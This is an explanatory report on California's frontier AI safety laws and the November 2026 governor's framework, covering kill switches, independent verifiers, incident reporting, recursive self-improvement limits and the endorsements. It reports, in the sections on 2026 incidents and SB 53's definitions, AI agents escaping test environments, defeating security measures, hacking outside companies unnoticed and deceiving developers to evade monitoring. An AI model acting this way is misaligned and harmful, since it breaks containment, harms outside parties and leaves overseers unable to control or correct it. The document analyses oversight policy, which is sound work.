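# Reactions to Governor Newsom's AI safety framework, November 2026

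## California's AI safety law before November 2026

On November 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report recommending mandatory safety standards, independent oversight and emergency shutdown powers for the most advanced artificial intelligence. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the recommendations with a panel of outside experts. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, called the recommendations sweeping and said they address catastrophic risk from AI systems. The next day the governor's office published a page of praise for the report from what it called "leaders from across the country".

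California's decisions about AI have effects well beyond the state because so many AI companies are based there, including, by the governor's count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. Several are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, but attempts in Washington at preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, have threatened California's rules. The state had spent two years developing those rules, an effort that began with a bill Newsom vetoed.

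### SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, passed the legislature in August 2024. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which covered mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued violators.

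The phrase "kill switch" entered California's debate through SB 1047's shutdown requirement. People have since used it to mean either a technical mechanism that a company builds and operates itself or an emergency shutdown authority, which is a state power to order a dangerous model switched off. SB 1047 would have required the mechanism without giving any agency the power to order its use, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

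OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, several other California Democrats in Congress, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed it. Opponents argued that holding developers responsible for what others did with their models would scare companies out of releasing them openly and burden the startups that build on them. OpenAI added that rules on national security should come from the federal government. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

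Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said the bill would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was deployed in a high-risk setting. The bill would have covered a large model that drafts marketing copy but not a small one that helps run a power grid. Supporters replied that dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, and that nobody knows at the time of training where a general-purpose model will be used. Size was probably not Newsom's only objection, since the law he signed a year later kept the same computing threshold but dropped most of the duties attached to it.

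Alongside the veto, Newsom announced on September 29, 2024 that he had signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to expand its work on the threats that generative AI could pose to critical infrastructure, including threats of mass casualties. He also convened a group of experts on frontier models, led by Li, UC Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, and former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In a June 2025 report, the group argued for a "trust but verify" policy, under which companies would disclose how they manage risk and the public would have some means of checking.

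### SB 53

That advice shaped Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also by Wiener. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *Executive Order N-5-26*, a briefing by the law firm Akin.

The statute defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A large frontier developer must also write, follow and publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments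 of the risk from using its models internally. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, which mattered a good deal in 2026. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), tampering with them, and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass also counts. A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if the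 deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

*Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the announcement from the governor's office, lists the remaining parts: whistleblower protections, a civil penalty that the attorney general can enforce, and a yearly review in which the Department of Technology recommends updates. The act also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, with a report due by January 1, 2027.

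SB 53 omitted SB 1047's shutdown requirement and compulsory outside audits. A company's framework had to describe how it used third-party assessors, but the company decided the extent of that use. The state therefore had a right to read developers' accounts of their own safety but very little means of verifying them.

### The two auditing laws of September 2026

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills meant to create a profession that could do the checking. Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, concerns independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The enacted text, which the legislative tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the methods for doing so. By January 1, 2028, the agency must develop application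 requirements, designation criteria, and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that misrepresents itself, has conflicts of interest or suffers lapses in its own cybersecurity.

An IVO may take money from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. It must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. This is roughly how financial auditing works, with the familiar weakness that the auditor has an incentive to please the client in order to be rehired.

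SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. Its sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. An earlier version, described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. Amendments of August 24 removed the commission and the provisions directing the state to develop minimum compliance standards, and made clear that a company could build and deploy AI in California without an IVO audit. BSA, the software industry's trade association, welcomed those changes in a letter but still opposed the bill because it considered a state-specific system for IVOs premature. The Senate approved the final text on August 30 by 37 votes to none. In a lawsuit over harm from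 an AI system, an audit done to a recognized standard is now relevant evidence, but not conclusive.

Assembly Bill 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must sign and date their reports, avoid financial interests that would impair their independence, and not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff. Members of the public can report misconduct through the registry. The legislature also loosened this bill before passing it. An earlier draft would have opened the registry in 2027 and barred an auditor from taking a job with an audited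 company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

The governor's office called the pair a first in the nation. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with an independent verification law for AI, after Connecticut and Virginia.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both bills. Neither law requires OpenAI to do anything, so its change of position is smaller than it looks. The company also used the occasion to ask Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step toward a system with "more required or expected audits". The next day, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires operators of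 companion chatbots to commission independent child safety audits, but frontier developers still faced no equivalent requirement.

### The incidents of 2026

By the time Newsom signed the auditing laws, the risks they addressed had become much less hypothetical. The recitals of *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued on September 18, describe in general terms what had happened. Individuals had apparently tried to use AI products to create bioweapons. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own over many steps, had worked alone and in groups to defeat the security measures around them and had hacked other companies, sometimes without anyone noticing for months. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, identified the developers as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had left their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked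 outside websites and companies. The year's incidents also included a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and several other industry leaders backed the call. President Trump dismissed such talk as a "conspiracy".

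These episodes exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rule. A developer could lose control of a model, in the ordinary sense, and have no clear duty to tell the state. If an agent broke into another company's systems but injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, the break-in might not count as a critical safety incident. The clause on deceiving the developer might cover some cases, but only if the behavior also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

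### Executive Order N-9-26

The September 18 order came nine days after the auditing laws, and its first two provisions moved up deadlines in those laws. The Government Operations Agency must now publish its requirements and criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and set up the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, thirteen months early. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins on January 1, 2029.

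The third provision led to the November report. It gave the agency until November 16, 2026, less than two months, to recommend changes to state law, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts. The recommendations had to address the technical feasibility and likely effectiveness of at least four measures:

- requiring large frontier developers to have IVOs on site in their labs for periodic audits and evaluations;
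- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with an IVO checking on an ongoing basis that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to take in a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those recently reported.

The on-site proposal is the origin of what people later called an embedded evaluator, an independent safety assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models. Unlike an auditor who reads finished documents, an embedded evaluator can see models before release and while the company's own staff are using them.

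Three of the four measures depend on independent verifiers, and the order specifies IVOs for each. In September 2026, California had no IVOs and no criteria for choosing them. Without the earlier deadline, a law requiring companies to give IVOs access could have taken effect before any were qualified. The measures would also change verification under SB 813 from an optional service into a condition of doing business for the largest developers.

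Kuang noted that the kill switch and some of the other ideas came from SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed two years before, and described the governor as a likely presidential contender in 2028. Political ambition may have contributed to the reversal. The incidents, which happened after the veto, clearly contributed too. The order put no new duty on any company. It directed state agencies to do work and expressly created no enforceable rights. But the November deadline left room for a special session of the legislature, an idea Newsom had raised the day before signing.

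Five days later the governor's office named four advisers in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, was the first White House chief digital officer and sits on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of new technology, was a senior adviser to the United States AI Safety Institute.

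All four praised the project in the announcement. Goldman said the order addressed "who verifies a frontier lab's safety claims" and whether anyone can reliably shut a model down. Nelson said the question was how to govern AI rather than whether to. The four have experience in government and institutional design, and according to the announcement, they would also consult technical researchers. The announcement lists nobody who had publicly opposed the order's approach.

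### The weeks before the report

On November 10, while the agency was finishing its work, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, on how to carry out SB 53. They found that several previously hypothetical risks had been documented in the year since the law passed, with models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorized access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Regulating early may lock in the wrong rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, so the law makes companies disclose what they know while officials learn enough to act.

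They concluded that SB 53 is a critical first step but should not be the last, and they identified three gaps. California needs more capacity to evaluate models and to assess what companies report about them. It needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also has to prepare for recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to design more capable successors with little or no human input. The first two gaps overlap heavily with what Newsom had already asked the agency to study, but RSI was not among the order's four topics.

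Cuéllar, one of the Carnegie writers, had co-led the 2025 report that the phrase "trust but verify" comes from, and had moved to Anthropic by the time the Carnegie piece was published. Another writer, Michael Chen, had gone to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These ties make the group's overall approval of SB 53 unsurprising, and give somewhat more weight to their view that it falls short.

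On November 16, two days before Newsom released the recommendations, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, one of the companies that the new rules would govern.

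## What the November 18 report recommends

Newsom released the November report in Washington, D.C., where he presented it as a blueprint for state legislation and called on Congress and President Trump to adopt its framework or build on it. The report does not change any law. The Government Operations Agency covered the four subjects assigned by the September order and went beyond them to recommend minimum safety standards, limits on recursive self-improvement, a broader definition of large companies, more protection for whistleblowers and a way to fund CalCompute.

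Two of the four panel members were blunter than the agency. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) quotes Alondra Nelson as saying that large technology companies had shown "a cavalier attitude toward risk". Rob Reich said that a frontier developer's staff cafeteria gets more oversight than the models the company designs. His comparison slightly understates SB 53's publishing and reporting requirements, but it is about right on inspection. A county health inspector can enter a company kitchen unannounced, while in November 2026 California law gave no state official or state-approved verifier a comparable right to enter a frontier developer and test a model.

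### Minimum standards set by the state

SB 53 holds large frontier developers to the promises in their own safety frameworks, but a company that promises little has little to break.

The agency recommends that the state set baseline standards and that independent bodies test whether companies meet them. Testing would run through "all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the press release from the governor's office. Johnson reports that the standards would cover safety, security and transparency, and that the state would refer to national and international standards when writing them.

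Verification is much more useful with a common standard. Suppose two developers have similar models, and one has promised to protect its model's weights against foreign intelligence services, while the other has promised ordinary corporate security. An auditor could pass both companies when checking each against its own framework, but might fail the second under a state standard for weight security.

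Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, described this part of the report as "state authority to create mandatory minimum safety standards". His comment appears in *What they are saying* (2026), the endorsement statement the governor's office published the next day. On that description, the legislature would choose a state body and tell it which subjects to cover, and the body would write and update the technical requirements. This suits a field in which a requirement can go out of date within a year, but companies would not know exactly what the law required until the rulemaking ended, possibly long after the bill passed.

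Borrowing from existing standards would save time and reduce conflicts with other governments' rules, but it may not supply the hardest parts of the framework. The best-known standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, mostly describe how an organization should manage risk. They do not specify how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to stop, so California would probably have to write some of those limits itself.

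The legislature had turned down something similar twelve weeks earlier, when it stripped minimum standards from SB 813. The agency has in effect asked legislators to reconsider.

### Which companies the rules would cover

The report's standards probably would not apply to every developer, although the governor's office advertised "baseline standards for all AI developers". A startup that builds a scheduling assistant on another company's model, for example, could not undergo testing through every stage of training because it trains no models. Johnson describes the requirement to demonstrate a working shutdown as one for developers of "large AI systems". AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party auditing of frontier AI, said in the endorsement statement that it agreed with the report about who should qualify as a "large frontier developer". There would be little reason to adjust that category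 if every developer had the same duties.

"All" most likely means that the same standards would apply to every company the law covers, whereas SB 53 lets each company write its own. Some basic standards could still apply to smaller frontier developers. The heaviest duties, including outside verification, seem to apply to the large ones, which the September order had also directed the agency to focus on.

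The agency would change which companies count as large. SB 53 combines a computing threshold with a revenue test of $500 million a year. AVERI's comment describes the alternative to the revenue test, under which "significant investment in AI R&D" would be enough, whatever the company's revenue.

A hypothetical independent laboratory has raised $4 billion from investors and spends $2 billion a year on chips and researchers. It has trained one model, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and uses that model mainly for its own research. Last year it earned $30 million from a few early customers. Under SB 53 it is a frontier developer but not a large one. Its duties are those that a California Assembly committee analysis describes for any frontier developer, chiefly a transparency report and incident reports. If $2 billion counts as significant investment, its position changes as follows.

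| Duty | SB 53 today | With the recommended changes |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report when it releases a new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of most critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours |
| Published safety framework that it must follow | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risk from using its models internally | No | Yes |
| Outside verification, with an embedded evaluator | No | Yes |

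The fourth row matters most for this laboratory. It has released almost nothing, so a transparency report triggered by release gives the state little information, and the risk it poses comes from what its models do inside the company. A revenue test is a poor way to find such companies because it measures how much a developer sells, and a laboratory trying to automate AI research may have good reasons not to sell its best model. The test is also slow, since a company that passes $500 million in January stays outside the large category until the following year. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so it already covers laboratories owned by big technology companies, and the change would mainly affect independent ones with rich investors.

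Legislators had moved in the opposite direction in 2025. According to the Assembly analysis, they raised the revenue threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, both to meet opponents' concerns. But the text of SB 53, reproduced by the policy archive ETO AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

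The computing threshold is a separate problem, which the agency appears not to have addressed. Neither the governor's summary of the recommendations nor Johnson's list includes a change to the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the hypothetical laboratory had trained its model with 8 × 10^25 operations, it would not be a frontier developer, and every entry in the middle column would be "no". Counting its research spending would not change this if the new test replaced only the revenue half of the definition. AVERI's wording could also mean that spending alone is enough, even without a model above the threshold, but "regardless of their revenue" suggests the narrower reading.

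This gap already affects released models. On December 4, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under SB 53 if it had ever trained a model above that threshold, but the law requires transparency reports only for new *frontier models*, so models below the threshold are exempt. The statute counts operations used in later fine-tuning, so the number of exempt models depends on whether Anthropic counted them too.

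Soon after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that more efficient training could produce riskier models below the computing threshold. DeepSeek's latest models already fell below it, although federal testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the Department of Technology to review the thresholds every year, starting in 2027. If the legislature adopts the spending test but leaves the computing threshold to that review, California could have much stricter rules that still miss some of the most capable models.

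### Licensed verifiers and embedded evaluators

SB 813 left the use of IVOs optional. The agency recommends that the state license IVOs, require large developers to use them, and be able to revoke the license of any IVO that lacks independence or technical skill.

The idea dates back at least to 2019, when Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, now a member of Newsom's panel, proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The government would set the goals and oversee the regulators, which would compete to find better ways to meet those goals. Private regulators can pay for scarce technical staff and change their methods faster than a state agency can, but they may also compete to be lenient, so the scheme depends on the government's willingness to revoke licenses.

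Revocation may be hard to use in practice. An IVO can already lose its state approval under SB 813, but the loss would hurt it more once verification is compulsory, because it could no longer do the work that the law requires. The developers it serves would also have to find another verifier. If California starts with three or four qualified IVOs, removing one could leave models untested for months. Financial regulators have faced this problem since 2002, when the collapse of Arthur Andersen left four firms to audit nearly all large public companies.

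Woodside's summary of the report begins with "mandatory embedded evaluators". In the September order, the governor had asked about IVOs on site for periodic audits. A few days later, his office described third parties embedded in the companies who would verify safety frameworks and independently assess safety evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). By November, the proposal had moved from periodic visits toward a continuing presence, and the office promised "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" in its release.

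Continuous presence matters because developers make many of their important decisions between releases. A developer may use a new model internally for months, give it access to the company's code, and let it run experiments before releasing it to customers. An embedded evaluator could check the company's summaries of the risk from that use against the company's records, and run further tests while the company could still change its plans. AVERI adds in its comment that the IVOs' first priority should be monitoring steps toward RSI, which would be nearly impossible to do off-site.

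An evaluator who works beside the same people every day may come to share their views. Partly for this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors at American power plants after at most seven years. Those inspectors work for the government, whereas an embedded evaluator would work for a private IVO whose income might depend on the company being evaluated.

### Who selects and pays the auditors

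The best evidence of this pressure in California's debate came from Rif Saurous, an auditor at the testing nonprofit METR. Saurous told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, which can decide whether to work with them again. Johnson quotes the remark beside the licensing proposal. It is one person's account and does not show that METR ever softened a finding, but it deserves some weight because METR gains nothing by admitting it. Having someone else pay for audits would not remove the pressure, because it also comes from the companies' control over access, which gives them leverage even over an evaluator that charges nothing.

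Johnson lists a recommendation that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer hire their own. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wrote in the endorsement statement that the report explicitly leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors. These accounts can both be right, because the agency wants state assignment considered but has not chosen it. Who pays is also undecided, although the proposal to fund CalCompute with a surcharge on "fees AI companies pay to auditors" assumes that the money will come from the companies in some form.

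The legislature could keep the arrangement in SB 813, under which the company chooses and pays its own IVO. It could instead have the state choose the IVO and the company pay. Or it could collect money from all developers and pay the IVOs from a common fund, which would separate each IVO most fully from the company it examines.

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the choice matters a great deal. Factories there ordinarily chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team recheck some of the readings. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they found that auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less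 likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and that the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that random assignment alone would be enough. Rechecking a smoke reading is also much easier than rechecking a judgment about whether a model might deceive its developer. In AI, unlike in Gujarat, an evaluator may need months to learn a developer's systems, and frequent rotation would waste that knowledge. A state official could assign an IVO for a fixed term of two or three years, which would keep some of the expertise while preventing the company from rewarding a friendly auditor with renewal.

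Johnson reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the evaluator's job and its pitfalls (*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). That partly justifies leaving the question open. Developers also have more reason to lobby over this part of the plan than any other, since a rule letting them choose their own verifiers would weaken much of the rest.

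### Emergency shutdown

Under the shutdown proposal, developers of large systems would have to write containment protocols, show that they can shut their models down, and have an independent party verify it. The state would also gain emergency shutdown authority, which SB 1047 did not include.

According to Johnson, the state could use its power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone awry. The governor's release mentions only "an emergency". Together, the two descriptions make the state's order a last resort. The company acts first because its engineers can see the problem and cut off the model within minutes. Woodside also mentions a power to "require corrective action", which would let officials demand a repair or restriction without stopping the whole model.

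Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) also describes the plan as several layers of intervention rather than an on-off switch. A single switch would be a bad tool for most emergencies. If one group of agents starts attacking outside websites, the developer can suspend those agents, cut off their internet access or revoke their passwords while the same model keeps answering questions for hospitals and schools. Turning off everything could do more harm than the incident, and an official with only that option may hesitate to use it.

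In a Newsweek interview, lawyer Parag Amin compared kill switches to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep by law. The comparison works for the developer's half of the plan, but the state's half is closer to a fire marshal's power to close a building. A statute granting that power would have to name the official who gives the order, define an emergency, and specify how quickly a company could challenge the order in court.

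Shutdown also works only on copies that the developer controls, whether on its own servers or rented ones. The developer cannot recall weights that it has released publicly or that someone has stolen, and an agent that has copied itself to an outside machine would be equally hard to reach. Verified containment before an incident would therefore protect the public more than the power to order a shutdown afterward.

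### Faster and wider incident reports

Developers would have to report most critical safety incidents to the state within 48 hours of discovering them, down from 15 days. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. Newsweek reports that developers would still have 24 hours for "imminent catastrophic risks". SB 53's existing 24-hour rule covers an imminent danger to even one person, but the law defines catastrophic risk as requiring mass casualties or enormous damage. If legislators copied the phrase into the statute with its current meaning, they could accidentally give companies more time to report a threat to a few people.

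The shorter deadline would have done little about the incidents of 2026 without a wider definition of what must be reported, since SB 53 may not require any report of a break-in that injures nobody. The governor's office and Johnson both say the recommendation would expand reporting as well as speed it up.

Even then, the 48 hours would start only when the developer discovered the incident. According to the September order, some intrusions by AI agents had gone unnoticed for months. A company that monitors its agents poorly could comply with a 48-hour rule and still tell the state long after the event, so the rule also needs the embedded evaluators or a monitoring standard.

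Quick reports are often wrong. After two days a developer may know that an agent reached an outside network but not how it did so or what it took. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach and lets them supply details in stages. California could likewise require a first notice within 48 hours, which would be enough to warn other developers and possible victims, and accept a full account later.

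### Limits on recursive self-improvement

Accounts of the report are most confusing on its recommendation about recursive self-improvement (RSI). Bullock joked that he had not expected to find on page six that "we're BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT". The governor's release lists a "power to cap the development and use" of RSI, and Johnson describes a recommendation to let government limit the use of AI to design AI.

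The agency recommends a power to impose limits, so adopting the recommendation would not itself ban anything. The governor's office also refers to capping "the most dangerous modes", which implies that officials would distinguish among uses. Bullock's joke is still partly right, because a state that can set a cap can set it at zero for a particular practice, which would be a ban for any company engaged in it.

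The effect of a limit on RSI therefore depends on how RSI is defined. The governor's release defines it as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Read strictly, that might apply to no developer, since a company could keep one employee to approve each step. Johnson's phrase, the use of AI to design AI, would cover ordinary work at every frontier developer, where models already write much of the code. A workable limit has to fall between the two, perhaps restricting how many research steps a model may take before a person reviews them, or whether a model may start a large training run by itself.

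Before the state could set such a limit, it would need to know how much of AI development is automated. The agency recommends that developers disclose how much computing they use for this automation. A developer divides its chips among training new models, serving customers, running experiments and operating AI agents that do research. If the agents' share rose from 5 percent to 40 percent in six months, officials would have a warning that people were doing less of the work, even if the company had released nothing. Embedded evaluators could check the figures.

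The measure will need careful accounting rules. If an agent designs an experiment and then launches a training run to test it, the agent may use very little computing and the training run a great deal, so a company's figure could be small or large depending on whether it counts the run. As models become more efficient, the same amount of research will take less computing, so a flat figure could hide rapid automation. Officials would learn more if developers also reported what their agents did and which decisions people still made.

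California has leverage because so many frontier developers and their staff are there, but a strict state cap on RSI would give those companies a reason to move their automated research to another state or country. Requiring disclosure carries less of that risk, which is one argument for starting with it.

### Whistleblowers and CalCompute

SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report certain dangers. The agency would extend that protection to contractors and former employees. Contractors do much of the work that reveals problems, including testing models for dangerous behavior before release. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators removed contractors from SB 53 while narrowing the bill in 2025. This is therefore another recommendation that would restore something the legislature gave up to pass the law.

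Companies can still sue former employees over confidentiality agreements or withhold their shares. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they criticized the company. The researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 spoke publicly when resigning, and a law that protects only current employees does little for people who quit in order to speak.

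In its last recommendation, the Government Operations Agency suggests funding CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. CalCompute, the public computing service that SB 53 set in motion, is supposed to give researchers and others fairer access to the computing that AI work requires. The agency is also responsible for the CalCompute framework due in January, according to the state's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*.

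The surcharge would raise little unless audits became compulsory and expensive. If developers together paid $100 million a year in audit fees, a 10 percent surcharge would raise $10 million. At $30,000 each, that would buy about 330 advanced chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The surcharge would also make audits more expensive, which would give companies a reason to buy only those the law requires. A charge based on a developer's research spending or computing would raise more without discouraging audits. Either charge could be hard to pass, because California's constitution treats many charges that pay for general public services as taxes, and new state taxes need a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature.

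## The governor's office statement of November 19 and the people it quotes

The governor's office headed its November 19 endorsement statement "What they are saying". Press offices in American politics routinely use this format, gathering favorable remarks, adding a headline and a short introduction, and sending the result to reporters. The office chose these quotations because they were supportive, so they are weak evidence of opinion in general. They do show who backed the report in its first two days and whose backing the governor wanted people to notice.

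### The framing

The governor's office wrote in its headline that "leaders from across the country" were celebrating a "nation-leading AI framework". In the short introduction, it called the recommendations sweeping and the momentum behind them historic, and contrasted California with Washington: "As Trump leaves AI companies to police themselves, California is leading."

The contrast suits a likely presidential candidate and repeats the previous day's press release, in which Newsom accused the president of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The people quoted mostly avoid it, and Jay Shooster, Jason Wolfe, Charlie Bullock, AVERI, Andrew Freedman and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra do not mention Trump. Freedman comes closest to national politics when he asks both the states and the federal government to require independent verification. A Republican who favored mandatory audits could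 have agreed with nearly all of these remarks and objected only to the statement's introduction.

The headline also makes it unclear what people were praising. Most of them had written about the new recommendations, which have no legal force, while the "framework" in the governor's publicity includes the laws already in effect. Becerra distinguishes the two, writing that California has the country's first frontier AI safety law but "does not yet have the strongest". That fits poorly with the headline's description of the state's framework as nation-leading.

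### When people wrote their comments

The governor's office published the endorsement statement, dated November 19, at 4:32 p.m. Pacific time that day. Its timestamp is 00:32 UTC on November 20 because California is eight hours behind UTC in November.

Five of the quotations link to individual posts on X. Freedman's links only to his X profile, which makes his wording harder to check, and Becerra's links to a release he sent to his mailing list.

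The links also show when people posted, because X builds each post's ID number from the time of posting. Dividing the number by 2^22 (4,194,304) gives the milliseconds since 01:42:54 UTC on November 4, 2010. For Bullock's post, the result is about 506.2 billion milliseconds, or 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on November 18. The governor's press release is timestamped 8:16 that morning.

| Author of the post | Posted (Pacific time) | Time since the press release |
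|---|---|---|
| Charlie Bullock | November 18, 11:04 a.m. | 2 hours 49 minutes |
| Jason Wolfe | November 18, 11:19 a.m. | 3 hours 3 minutes |
| Thomas Woodside | November 18, 12:30 p.m. | 4 hours 15 minutes |
| AVERI | November 18, 12:39 p.m. | 4 hours 24 minutes |
| Jay Shooster | November 19, 11:23 a.m. | 27 hours 8 minutes |

Four of the five responded within half a working day. Bullock described the incident reporting section as great "on a quick first read". The responses are first impressions from people who already knew the subject well, and they may have changed their minds about details since.

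The posts have an advantage over the testimonials that press offices usually print because they seem to have been written for colleagues and followers, and the governor's office kept some remarks that a speechwriter would have cut, including Bullock's admission that he had expected the kill switch proposal to be "kind of silly". It also kept AVERI's request for a special session of the legislature, which put pressure on the governor himself.

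### Sponsors of California's existing laws

Woodside and Freedman come from organizations that sponsored the laws the report would build on. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill or helps draft it and then lobbies for it, while a legislator carries it as the author. Secure AI Project, which Woodside co-founded, was one of three sponsors of SB 53, along with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

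In July 2025 the bill also let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Legislators later removed that power, along with the protection for contractors. The November report returns to both subjects, so Woodside was partly welcoming ideas that his own organization had sponsored. His approval is therefore predictable, but he is also unusually well placed to judge whether the recommendations would restore what the bill lost.

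The governor's office printed Freedman's name without an affiliation, but his X handle, AndrewFATHOM, refers to Fathom, which he co-founded and which sponsored the IVO law, SB 813. He was previously Colorado's director of marijuana coordination, responsible for putting legalization into practice. In that role he helped the state build a regulatory system while federal law still prohibited the drug.

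Freedman's organization, Fathom, has a large stake in the IVO model, and the report had just recommended making this policy, Fathom's main one, compulsory for the largest developers. Freedman called the report "a full-throated endorsement of IVOs". In the same post he congratulated Gillian Hadfield, the panel member who had proposed a similar system in 2019. This doesn't make his judgment wrong, but a reader who sees only his name would take him for a disinterested observer.

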